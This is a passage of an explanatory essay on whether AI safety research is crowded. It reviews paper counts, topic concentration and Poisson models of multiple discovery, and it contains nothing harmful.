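# Bibliometric evidence of duplicated effort and falling novelty in AI safety research

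## What crowding means and how papers could reveal it

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including how many papers a field produces, who writes them, which earlier papers they cite and what words they use. It is relevant to a practical dispute in AI safety research. Some researchers argue that parts of the field are crowded, meaning that so many people work on a question that each further project adds little. If they are right, newcomers and funders would do better to choose other questions. Crowding should be detectable in publications, for example when two teams publish the same result in the same month. How strongly such evidence supports the claim depends on exactly what the claim is and how much of the work behind a paper is visible in it.

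### The field and its publications

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, describe AI safety as mainly technical research that aims to find and avoid unintended behaviour in AI systems, and they concede that the term has no clear boundary. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counts only work on highly capable systems and the large risks they pose, such as misuse or loss of human control, and puts the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broad definition that includes, for example, methods for keeping an image classifier accurate when its data are noisy. Silva calls such definitions a design choice. The choice matters here because it determines the set of papers in which duplication is measured.

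On most definitions, the empirical work falls into about ten areas. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs by studying the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Alignment training adjusts a model's behaviour after its first round of training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Adversarial robustness researchers study inputs designed to make a system fail, and defences against them. Red-teamers attack a model as a hostile user would, so that its developer learns of the weak points first. Safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests and answers. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can check work that is too long or too hard for them to judge unaided. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could give real help with, say, a cyberattack. Monitoring means checking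 a model's outputs, or the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. Unlearning removes particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators and study how the operators could still get useful work out of it safely.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) groups technical safety research more coarsely, into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and the resilience of society when systems fail. Under any scheme, an area is much larger than a single research question, so one interpretability technique could easily be crowded even if interpretability as a whole is not.

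Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. Three of the largest are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a full paper, other researchers review it, and the conference accepts between 20 and 30 percent of submissions, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 survey of accepted papers at the three. Safety papers make up a fast-growing share of those accepted. Many authors also post a preprint, a version of the paper that they put online themselves, before review or without it. Preprints are important for studying duplication because their dates are usually closer than conference dates to when the work was finished.

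Much safety work never reaches a conference's main programme. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that it often appears first on preprint servers, and that some communities hold their discussions on web forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leaves out preprints, workshop papers (shorter papers for small meetings attached to a conference), reports and blog posts, and states that these make up a large part of the field. A count of duplicates among accepted papers would therefore miss the duplication when a result appears in a blog post and, a year later, in somebody else's conference paper.

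Bibliometric studies sort papers by citations or by text, and Toner and Acharya used both. They began with a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by citation links, and listed the clusters where at least 5 percent of papers contained safety keywords and at least half were about AI. They then read titles to discard clusters on other topics. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped the clusters where less than 40 percent of the sample looked relevant. Grouping papers by citation brought in related papers that didn't contain the keywords.

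Text methods now rely largely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A program converts each abstract into an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings serves as a measure of how much the abstracts differ. Two papers can be close without sharing any distinctive phrase. They can also be close when one reports that a method works and the other that it fails, because the subject is the same.

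### The claim is about the next paper

Marginal value is what one more paper or project adds, given all the other work in the field. If V(n) is the total value of the work on a question after n projects, the average value of a project is V(n)/n, while the marginal value of the next one is V(n+1) − V(n). The crowding claim is that this marginal value has become small, which in practice means small compared with what the same people could add on another question.

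A field can have produced a great deal and still be crowded in this sense. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives an example in which 1,000 people have each contributed 10 units of value to an area, and one more person would add 5. If that person joined, the average would fall only from 10 to about 9.995, but their decision should depend on the 5 units they would add. Important discoveries in interpretability therefore don't show that the field is uncrowded, and calling it crowded doesn't insult the people who made those discoveries.

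A question can also have many people working on it without being crowded. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how the chance that a scientific method succeeds depends on the number of people using it, and considered two shapes of curve. In one, the early workers add most and each later one adds less. In the other, the chance rises slowly until there is a critical mass of workers, then rises faster, and flattens only as the method nears the limit of what it can deliver. On the second curve, a question can also have low marginal value because too few people work on it, and the tenth worker may add more than the second. Kitcher also records a case, suggested by a colleague, in which extra workers do harm, because too many observers in the field can disturb the animals they are studying.

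We cannot infer the value of the next paper from the number of papers so far without knowing the curve. Oesterheld (2020) makes a corresponding point about charitable causes in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*. People tend to measure the resources that have already gone into a cause because these are easier to measure than the rate at which returns diminish, but it is difficult to infer that rate from the resources.

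There are theoretical reasons to expect some crowding in science generally. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) note that credit for a discovery goes almost entirely to whoever makes it first, although society benefits equally whoever makes it. In their model, this mismatch leads rival teams to choose projects that are too similar. In a later model by Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), competition draws too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns, so a crowded area can still be an important one. In machine learning, *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026), a paper on software that proposes research directions, warns that such tools could worsen herding, and remarks that when a field is converging "piling on adds the least marginal value". These arguments and models make crowding plausible but don't show where it has happened.

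People often pair the complaint about crowding with a separate one about how researchers choose problems. The blog post *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that most safety researchers work on problems because they are easy, when they should be working on the likely bottlenecks to human survival. This could be true even if no two papers resembled each other, so measures of duplication and novelty provide little evidence for or against it.

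### Four ways for one paper to resemble another

Similar papers are the obvious evidence for crowding, but papers can be similar for different reasons. In a hypothetical experiment that will help distinguish these reasons, a team in Lyon takes a publicly downloadable chat model and trains it further on 200 harmless cooking questions. The model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests before this training and 60 percent afterwards.

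A team in Toronto has been running the same experiment since the spring, unaware of the work in Lyon. Its preprint appears three weeks after Lyon's and reports a fall from 94 to 62 percent. The Toronto preprint is an independent duplicate, a paper that reaches essentially the same result as another without drawing on it. The two teams have made a multiple discovery, which is the same discovery made independently by two or more teams. The Toronto team has also been scooped, meaning that it lost priority because another team published the same result first.

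Researchers in Seoul read the Lyon paper and doubt it, so they rebuild the experiment from its description and run it again to see whether the 60 percent holds up. Deliberately repeating an earlier study to check its result is called replication.

Two years later, after several groups have confirmed the effect, a team in Leeds reports that training on cooking questions weakens refusals in the same model. The team uses much the same data as the earlier studies and no stricter test. The Leeds paper is redundant, whether or not it cites the Lyon paper, because its main claims were already established and it adds no useful check on them.

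A team in Nairobi accepts the Lyon result and repeats the training on a model ten times as large, where refusals fall only to 80 percent. Their paper is an incremental extension, meaning that it builds openly on an earlier paper and changes one element. It may add very little, or quite a lot if developers had assumed that large models were unaffected.

Only the Leeds paper is plainly a poor use of effort. Toronto's is harder to judge. Dasgupta and Maskin write society's gain from two rival teams as max{x₁, x₂}, the better of the two outputs, so repeating a discovery adds nothing. But they say in a footnote that independent confirmation "is a different matter altogether". Toronto's 62 percent makes Lyon's 60 percent more believable, even though nobody planned a replication. The judgment also depends on when it is made. In the spring, nobody knew whether either team would succeed, so a second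 attempt was some insurance against the failure of the first. For that reason, Dasgupta and Maskin hold that parallel research need not be waste. The value of a further attempt depends on the odds of success and on how similar the attempts are.

Readers cannot tell from a paper's wording alone which kind it is. Toronto's preprint would have been redundant if it had been posted unchanged two years later. Classifying a paper correctly requires knowing what its authors had read and how well established the result was at the time. A question can also be crowded without any duplicates, if the people working on it avoid overlapping by dividing it into smaller and smaller extensions.

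### Five measures

Nobody can observe marginal value directly, so bibliometric studies use proxies, which are quantities they can measure instead. Five proxies are relevant to crowding. Direct measurements of duplication in safety research are scarce, and many of the available numbers come from machine learning as a whole or from other sciences.

- Counts of near-simultaneous papers record how often several teams publish on the same idea within a short period. To support the crowding claim, they would have to show that many of these papers are independent duplicates and that the later ones add little.
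- Scooping rates give the share of projects that lose priority to another team. They would have to be high on the supposedly crowded questions, and the scooped projects would have to contribute little beyond what the winners had published.
- Citation concentration is the degree to which a few papers receive most of a field's citations. It would have to show that later researchers could have done without the rarely cited papers, as opposed to merely overlooking them.
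- A novelty score is a number meant to say how far a paper departs from earlier work, which the analyst represents by a reference pool, the set of earlier papers against which to judge it. Scores would have to fall as more people join a question, and low scores would have to go with low value. The disruption index, often grouped with them, is high when later papers cite a work without citing the work's own references.
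- The share of papers that restate known findings is the most direct of the five. It would have to show that a large part of new work consists of redundant papers, with replications and useful extensions kept out of the count.

### Effort and value outside the text

All five proxies use published text or citations, whereas the crowding claim concerns effort and value. If the Toronto team had given up on the day Lyon's preprint appeared, for example, months of duplicated work would have left no publication. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that histories of science seldom record failed attempts at a problem, and conclude that the known multiple discoveries understate how much effort scientists duplicate. Arb Research, which compiles a yearly review of technical safety work from public papers and posts, acknowledges that the review mostly captures problems one can already write a paper about.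 If two companies ran the same experiment on their own models and neither published it, no bibliometric study would detect the duplication.

Value is even harder to judge from a paper's text. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* does not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. Its authors wanted to include this score but left it out because language models judged it poorly and even human judgements sometimes contradicted one another. An abstract gives a paper's topic and main result, but it seldom shows whether a developer later changed a training method because of the paper, or whether other teams would soon have found the same result.

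## How many safety papers there are and which topics they cover

Calculating what fraction of safety papers are duplicates requires a count of all safety papers. Counts for 2025 range from 744 to 3,813 because researchers collect papers from different sources and define the field differently. These choices also affect how many papers each topic appears to have.

### Assembling a collection

The simplest way to find safety papers is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and a list of 114 safety keywords, ranging from "existential risk" to "testing". When they tried the list on papers they had labelled by hand, it matched 91 percent of the safety papers but also 41 percent of the others, which is unsurprising because many papers mention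 testing.

They therefore used a language model as a second filter, to check whether each paper that had matched a safety or ethics keyword made its main contribution to either field. This cut 11,831 papers to 6,442, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords. Unlike a keyword search, a language model can use context to work out what a word means. Silva points out that "alignment", for example, can refer to human values or to lining up two images.

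A language model classifies papers by whatever definition researchers give it. Silva, who also used language models, looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found that only 27 percent counted as safety under the narrower definition in *Whose Safety?*. About a third were reliability or explanation research on ordinary systems, another third were general machine learning, and the rest were ethics. A duplication rate for "safety research" could therefore describe either of two largely different sets of papers, depending on the definition.

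Different models can also classify papers differently under the same definition. Silva's procedure began with a quick screening of every paper, followed by a closer reading that removed papers where safety was only a side note and reduced 3,172 candidates to 2,182. When Silva had a different model repeat the work, the two agreed on 98 percent of papers at the first step and 85 percent at the second. Most papers pass the second step, so the models would often agree there by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was only 0.46.

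*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a newcomer to the field, used citations to find safety papers. It started from about 350 known papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out the roughly 3,000 that were clearly about safety. It acknowledges that the resulting collection leans towards the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts. At first the collection contained nothing from Distill, an online journal that had published some of the founding work in interpretability.

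*What holds AI safety together?* uses a hand-picked collection meant to contain the 200 papers that practitioners regard as the canon. The selection started with landmark papers and expanded through forums and prominent researchers. This kind of collection is useful for studying who works with whom but nearly useless for measuring duplication, because redundant papers seldom become landmarks.

Missing papers can make a field's output appear to change. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) initially saw the number of alignment preprints fall sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that their data was incomplete, because they had extended an older list of preprints by hand. So they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it over the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, the main preprint server for the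 field. With the papers it found included, the number of preprints rose as fast as the number of posts.

### Growth at three conferences

The most detailed series comes from the 2026 survey of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which is published as an online tracker. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts: safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class holds 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent.

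| Year | On safety | All accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of papers accepted at the three conferences rose by about a third, while the number of safety papers almost quadrupled. The missing NeurIPS papers lower the 2026 count but probably have little effect on safety's share of accepted papers, which is similar at all three conferences.

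Most of this growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The tracker searched the affiliations and acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. The number of connected papers rose thirtyfold, while their share fell from more than half to 16 percent. The tracker estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would raise the 2026 share by only one or two percentage points.

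The three organisations that led the most papers each led only about 2% of the 2,328. MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48. Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42, though DeepMind researchers are authors on 107.

An influx of outsiders could produce duplication if the newcomers have not read what the specialists wrote on forums. The apparent influx could also be partly a change of vocabulary. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so a team that used to present its work as robustness and now presents it as protection against misuse might move into the safety class without changing what it does. The tracker concludes that field-builders should try to improve the quality and diversity of research, not only add papers and researchers. That advice is consistent with the crowding claim,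 but growth figures alone can't establish the claim.

### Wider and broader counts

Silva covers ten conferences: the tracker's three, another general AI conference, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. The number of safety papers at these conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent.

Silva found 1,282 safety papers for 2025, compared with 744 in the tracker, but the shares are close, at 6.4 and 6.1 percent. Applying the tracker's share to the 20,160 papers in Silva's collection for that year gives about 1,220, so the extra conferences Silva covers can account for nearly all of the gap.

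The two studies differ more on which topics the papers cover. In the tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's data for 2020, more than half of safety papers were about understanding models. One likely reason for the difference is that Silva classifies the robustness of narrow image-recognition systems as reliability, which removes much of the early robustness work from Silva's count.

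Older counts used far looser boundaries. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes data on research trends, and its report *The state of global AI safety research* put the total at about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The tracker has 114 papers for 2019 to 2022. ETO searched a vast database of academic articles instead of a few conferences, and it also defined safety more broadly. Its *How we define AI safety* includes research on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real-world use. Prominent groups of papers in ETO's count covered algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from.

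ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with a warning that the program that identified them sometimes makes mistakes. Safety made up about 2 percent of AI research in both editions, even though the number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over each period, because AI research as a whole was also growing. Both editions end before the steepest rise in the tracker's series, so their figures are out of date.

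*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 351 safety preprints on arXiv in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, using one combined keyword search and counting each paper once. It also reports a separate search for each topic, but advises against adding up those results because one paper can match several searches. The counts also depend on the search terms. Dropping the bare word "interpretability", which had brought in a great deal of general machine learning, cut the count for that topic severalfold.

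Another of those searches covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of alignment training that rewards answers human raters prefer, along with related methods. It found 25 preprints from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, but companies now use it routinely to build commercial chatbots. An analyst's decision about whether to count all of that work as safety research could change the 2025 total by more than a thousand papers.

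### How concentrated the topics are

The tracker divides its 2,328 papers into 17 subfields, some of which have unfamiliar names. Research on scheming and deception covers the search for models that pursue hidden aims. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems have interests of their own that matter morally.

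A common way to express how unevenly a total is spread is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Here s₁ is the first subfield's share of all papers, and N is the number of subfields. H would be 1 if one subfield had every paper, and 1/N if all the subfields were the same size. Squaring the shares gives large subfields most of the weight.

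| Subfield | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 0.0796 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 0.0385 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 0.0164 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 0.0151 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 0.0073 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 0.0050 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 0.0006 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | 0.0005 |
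| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 0.0004 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 0.0002 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 0.0001 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | under 0.0001 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% | under 0.0001 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% | under 0.0001 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% | under 0.0001 |

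The last column adds up to about 0.16. Dividing 1 by the unrounded total gives 6.1, so the papers are about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over six subfields. The eleven smallest subfields hardly affect the result. The same calculation on the 19 subfields in Silva gives 0.20, which is equivalent to an even spread over about five subfields.

Both values depend on where the analyst draws the lines between subfields, so neither is high or low in any absolute sense. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming overlap, and merging them would raise the tracker's index to almost 0.20 with the same set of papers. Splitting interpretability into three equal parts would instead lower it to 0.11, equivalent to nine subfields.

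The index also doesn't measure whether the papers in a subfield repeat one another. If the 657 interpretability papers dealt with 600 different questions and the nine control papers all dealt with one, control would be the repetitive subfield, although it contributes almost nothing to the index. Interpretability researchers do study different models, different parts of those models and different behaviours. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* similarly objected that its adversarial-robustness label groups together several kinds of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), including those that need access to the model's internal numbers and those that don't.

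Finer categories help a little. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to sort more than 100,000 papers from 22 AI conferences into over 300 topics. They report that safety and robustness topics grew fastest, and that preference alignment alone passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Growth since 2020 is hard to judge from their data because they have only 264 papers for that year from a group of five conferences that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while the tracker has 3,669 from those three alone. Even a topic as narrow as preference alignment contains many separate questions.

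Changes in a topic's share of papers can also mislead. Conference output on agent foundations stayed roughly level, with six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Silva describes the topic as having almost disappeared and reports that its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent, but the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282 over the same period.

### What conference counts miss

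Silva's count has the same gaps as the tracker's. It also excludes the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests of models, so there may be more evaluation work than the table shows.

Missing papers distort a count of duplicates more than a count of papers, because a duplicate shows up only if both papers are in the collection. A collection with a random fraction f of all papers contains about f² of the duplicate pairs. The tracker lists 744 papers for 2025, about a fifth of the number of preprints in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The two collections use different definitions, but if the tracker held a random fifth of the field, it would contain about one in 25 of the field's duplicate pairs.

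Studies that rely on a publication database can miss company research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies with six universities. OpenAlex, a large open database of academic work, had no papers from Anthropic, one of the most active safety developers, so the researchers had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own websites. Their final set had 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 383 of them from companies.

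Some other work is deliberately left unpublished. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and posts before release, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Another reason to skip conferences is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said in the same article that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field.

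These omissions affect some kinds of research more than others. Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment preprints, and found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. They used embeddings to divide the texts into five groups. The largest, with 988 items, was alignment foundations, which deals with basic concepts and includes much of what others call agent foundations. Of the tracker's 2,328 papers, 27 are on agent foundations. Part of the difference arises because Kirchner and colleagues stopped in 2022, and part because they counted forum posts, which can be much shorter than papers. One researcher wrote 154 of the items in the alignment foundations group. Even so, a reader who knew only the conference figures would think that almost nobody worked on these questions.

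Conference counts are therefore a poor basis for judging whether empirical work is more crowded than conceptual work. Differences in subfield size also distort the comparison. Nine control papers form only 36 pairs, whereas 657 interpretability papers form 215,496. If any two papers in the same subfield had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the same result, we would expect about 215 duplicate pairs in interpretability and most likely none in control. Interpretability would look far more repetitive even though the chance of duplication was the same for each pair. A fair comparison would have to adjust for the number of papers and include the forum posts and reports where much of the smaller subfields' work appears.

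### Whether anyone has measured duplication in safety research

No published bibliometric study of AI safety appears to report how many papers in the field are redundant or independently duplicate other work. Existing studies address other questions. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, used the Scopus database to map keywords, citations and partnerships between countries, and found that 82 percent of the publications dated from the last five years. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write with others in their own group. Strauss and colleagues looked for neglected topics rather than crowded ones.

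*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to check at least 30 alignment papers for five signs of good or bad research practice, and reports a trial on ten. Those ten usually state their limitations openly, but the five signs don't include whether a paper repeats an earlier one.

Some of the data needed to measure duplication directly already exists. Kirchner and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both computed embeddings for large sets of papers, and someone could use these to list the closest pairs and read them. Neither team did so, since both wanted a map of topics. Claude also scored every paper in the database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* for novelty, but the database's author advises readers not to rely much on the scores and has not analysed them. The author also says that most of the nearly 4,000 papers seem insubstantial,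 but this is one newcomer's impression, and the complaint is mainly that academics write papers to advance their careers, not that the papers duplicate one another.

The most specific claim of duplication is anecdotal. Transformer reports that language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. If they are right, much of the duplication consists of safety papers repeating older work from outside the field, and a search for duplicates among safety papers alone would miss it. The article does not list the methods or estimate how often this happens.

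## Counting near-simultaneous papers on the same idea

When many teams work on a question, several should sometimes reach the same answer within a few months. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, mentions a list of about 150 such cases that two sociologists compiled in 1922. Merton's own list, published in 1961, has 264 and covers science in general between 1600 and 1950. Merton defined multiple discoveries broadly, including findings that somebody made again years later without knowing of the first.

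Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, that lists like this one prove only that multiple discovery is possible, because nobody drew them from a complete survey of ideas. Turning the 264 cases into a rate requires estimating how many discoveries only one team made and how many possible discoveries everyone missed.

### How much duplication chance produces

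The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of causing it. Lipton (2011), in *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos*, applies it to mathematics, counting from when researchers first conceive of a theorem and treating each proof as an arrival, like a bus at a stop. The model assumes that researchers work in isolation, which Lipton considers much closer to the truth before e-mail and good international telephone lines.

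Let μ be the average number of independent attempts per idea, counting only attempts that succeed, or would succeed if nobody else got there first. The probability that exactly k teams find a given idea is

P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance that everybody misses the idea is P(0) = e^(−μ), and the chance that exactly one team finds it is P(1) = μ · e^(−μ). Among the ideas that somebody does find, the share with two or more discoverers is therefore

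(1 − e^(−μ) − μ · e^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ)) = 1 − μ / (e^μ − 1)

| Average attempts per idea (μ) | Ideas everybody misses | Discoveries that are multiples | Attempts that repeat another team's discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% | 21% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% | 57% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 68% |

With one attempt per idea on average, 42 percent of discoveries are multiples, and researchers still miss 37 percent of the ideas. Doubling the effort cuts the missed ideas to 14 percent but raises the share of multiples to 69 percent. In this model, a field with almost no duplication would miss almost every idea, so some duplication normally accompanies good coverage.

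The column of missed ideas also shows the chance that one more successful attempt yields something new. If another team succeeds on an idea picked at random, the chance that no other team finds that idea is e^(−μ), which falls from 37 percent at μ = 1 to 14 percent at μ = 2. Merton suggested looking for an optimum amount of redundancy, the point beyond which further attempts hardly raise the chance of a solution, but admitted that he was far from working out how to calculate it.

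### Do the historical counts fit?

Merton's 1961 paper grouped the 264 cases by number of discoverers. The right-hand column below shows the Poisson model's predictions for 1,000 ideas with μ = 1.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

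The agreement is striking for discoveries made independently by two to four people, and it persuaded the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton that chance explains most of the pattern. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of earlier papers, describes a 1978 analysis in which the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in the 1922 list. In 1979 Simonton tested rival explanations on 579 multiples and again found the most support for chance, ahead of the theory that discoveries come when the time is ripe.

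Brannigan and Wanner thought that communication should matter, because scientists who hear of a discovery stop looking for it. They proposed a variant of the Poisson model in which one discovery changes the odds of the next. Simonton replied in 1986 that the data showed very little of this effect. The variance equals the mean in a Poisson distribution, and the two were nearly equal in the historical lists. One discovery made another slightly more likely, the opposite of what Brannigan and Wanner expected.

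Simonton also estimated that researchers miss over a third of possible discoveries. That figure deserves less trust than the fit to the doubles and triples. In six separate computer simulations, Simonton varied factors such as whether researchers communicated their successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of ideas that everyone missed. So we can't infer how much has gone undiscovered from even a perfect fit to the counts we can see.

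The simple model fits the last row of the table badly. It predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers, but Merton's list has eleven. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution allows in all four datasets they examined: Merton's list, Simonton's, 880 cases from a databank of protein structures, and a set drawn from a database of over 40 million journal articles. (They put Simonton's collection at 1,434 cases, while the 1979 abstract gives 579.) The disagreement with Simonton is probably smaller than it looks. The 179 doubles and 51 triples dominate any overall measure of fit, so a model that predicts them well can fit well overall even if it fails badly on the eleven cases in the last row.

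### What a long tail implies

The natural explanation is that μ differs from one idea to another. In an invented example, 1,000 teams each make one successful attempt at one of 1,000 possible ideas. If all the ideas are equally attractive, each draws one attempt on average (μ = 1), and the teams find about 632 ideas, 264 of them more than once. If instead 100 fashionable ideas draw 5.5 attempts each on average and the other 900 draw 0.5, the total effort is the same, but the teams find only about 454 ideas. About 47 ideas then have six or more discoverers, compared with an average of less than one when all ideas are equally attractive.

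The share of discoveries that are multiples is nearly the same in both cases, at 42 percent with the even spread and 39 percent with the clustered one, although the clustered teams miss 55 percent of the ideas instead of 37. An overall duplication rate can therefore look ordinary while effort is badly distributed. Another attempt on one of the fashionable ideas has a 0.4 percent chance of finding something that nobody else finds, compared with 61 percent for an attempt on one of the others. The number of papers in the largest groups of duplicates therefore matters more for the crowding claim than the overall rate.

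Attempts do cluster in practice. Clancy cites structural biology, where the most popular cluster of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one, and concludes that redundancy is common for ideas that look important in advance and rare for the rest. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gives two reasons why several people might converge on a result. One is an "unlocking idea", an advance that puts other results within reach. For example, at least three independent proofs of one theorem about Moufang loops, a kind of algebraic structure, appeared around 2003, and all depended on a 70-page classification from 1987. The other is fast growth, because a new and expanding area attracts many clever newcomers who are likely to uncover the same basic truths independently. AI safety research fits that description rather well.

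Whitty also proposes an opposing effect. When a result depends on very heavy machinery, the few people who can use it tend to coordinate. The same might be true of safety experiments that need a leading company's unreleased models, though the few people who could run them may be unable to talk to each other.

Simonton suspected that the lists greatly undercount multiples with few discoverers. If historians overlook many doubles but seldom miss a discovery that nine people made, the long tail will look heavier than it is.

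The new data set from Li and colleagues has a different weakness. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a high disruption index, and counted papers with the same most-cited reference as one multiple discovery. This works well for Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who both reformulated a theorem of Kurt Gödel in the 1930s. But a famous paper can inspire successors that make different discoveries. As evidence that a paper and its most-cited reference address the same problem, Li and colleagues report that the two shared a field 62 percent of the time, against 1.5 percent for random pairs. Their fields are as broad as molecular biology, so this is weak evidence that two successors made the same discovery.

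Selecting papers by disruption index may also remove some of the clearest cases, because co-discoverers who cite each other are likely to drop out of the sample. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that one citation between two co-discoverers can sharply lower a paper's score. In 1964 Peter Higgs published an explanation of why particles have mass, as did François Englert and Robert Brout independently. Higgs cited the other paper, and that one citation moves his paper from the top 1.3 percent for disruption to the bottom 0.1 percent.

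### Finding simultaneous papers by program

Merton and Simonton relied on historical records. Programs can search millions of papers, but they need some sign that two papers report the same thing.

Papers that report the same discovery can be identified by how later papers cite them. A biologist who states a protein's function and cites two papers in the same parentheses is probably crediting both with the finding. Clancy recounts that Michaël Bikard used this habit to search PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for pairs that later papers frequently cited together in one set of parentheses. Each paper needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full text so that the program could locate the parentheses. The search found 10,927 pairs. These showed other signs of simultaneous discovery. The paired papers were similar in wording and close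 in date, and journals had often printed them back to back in the same issue.

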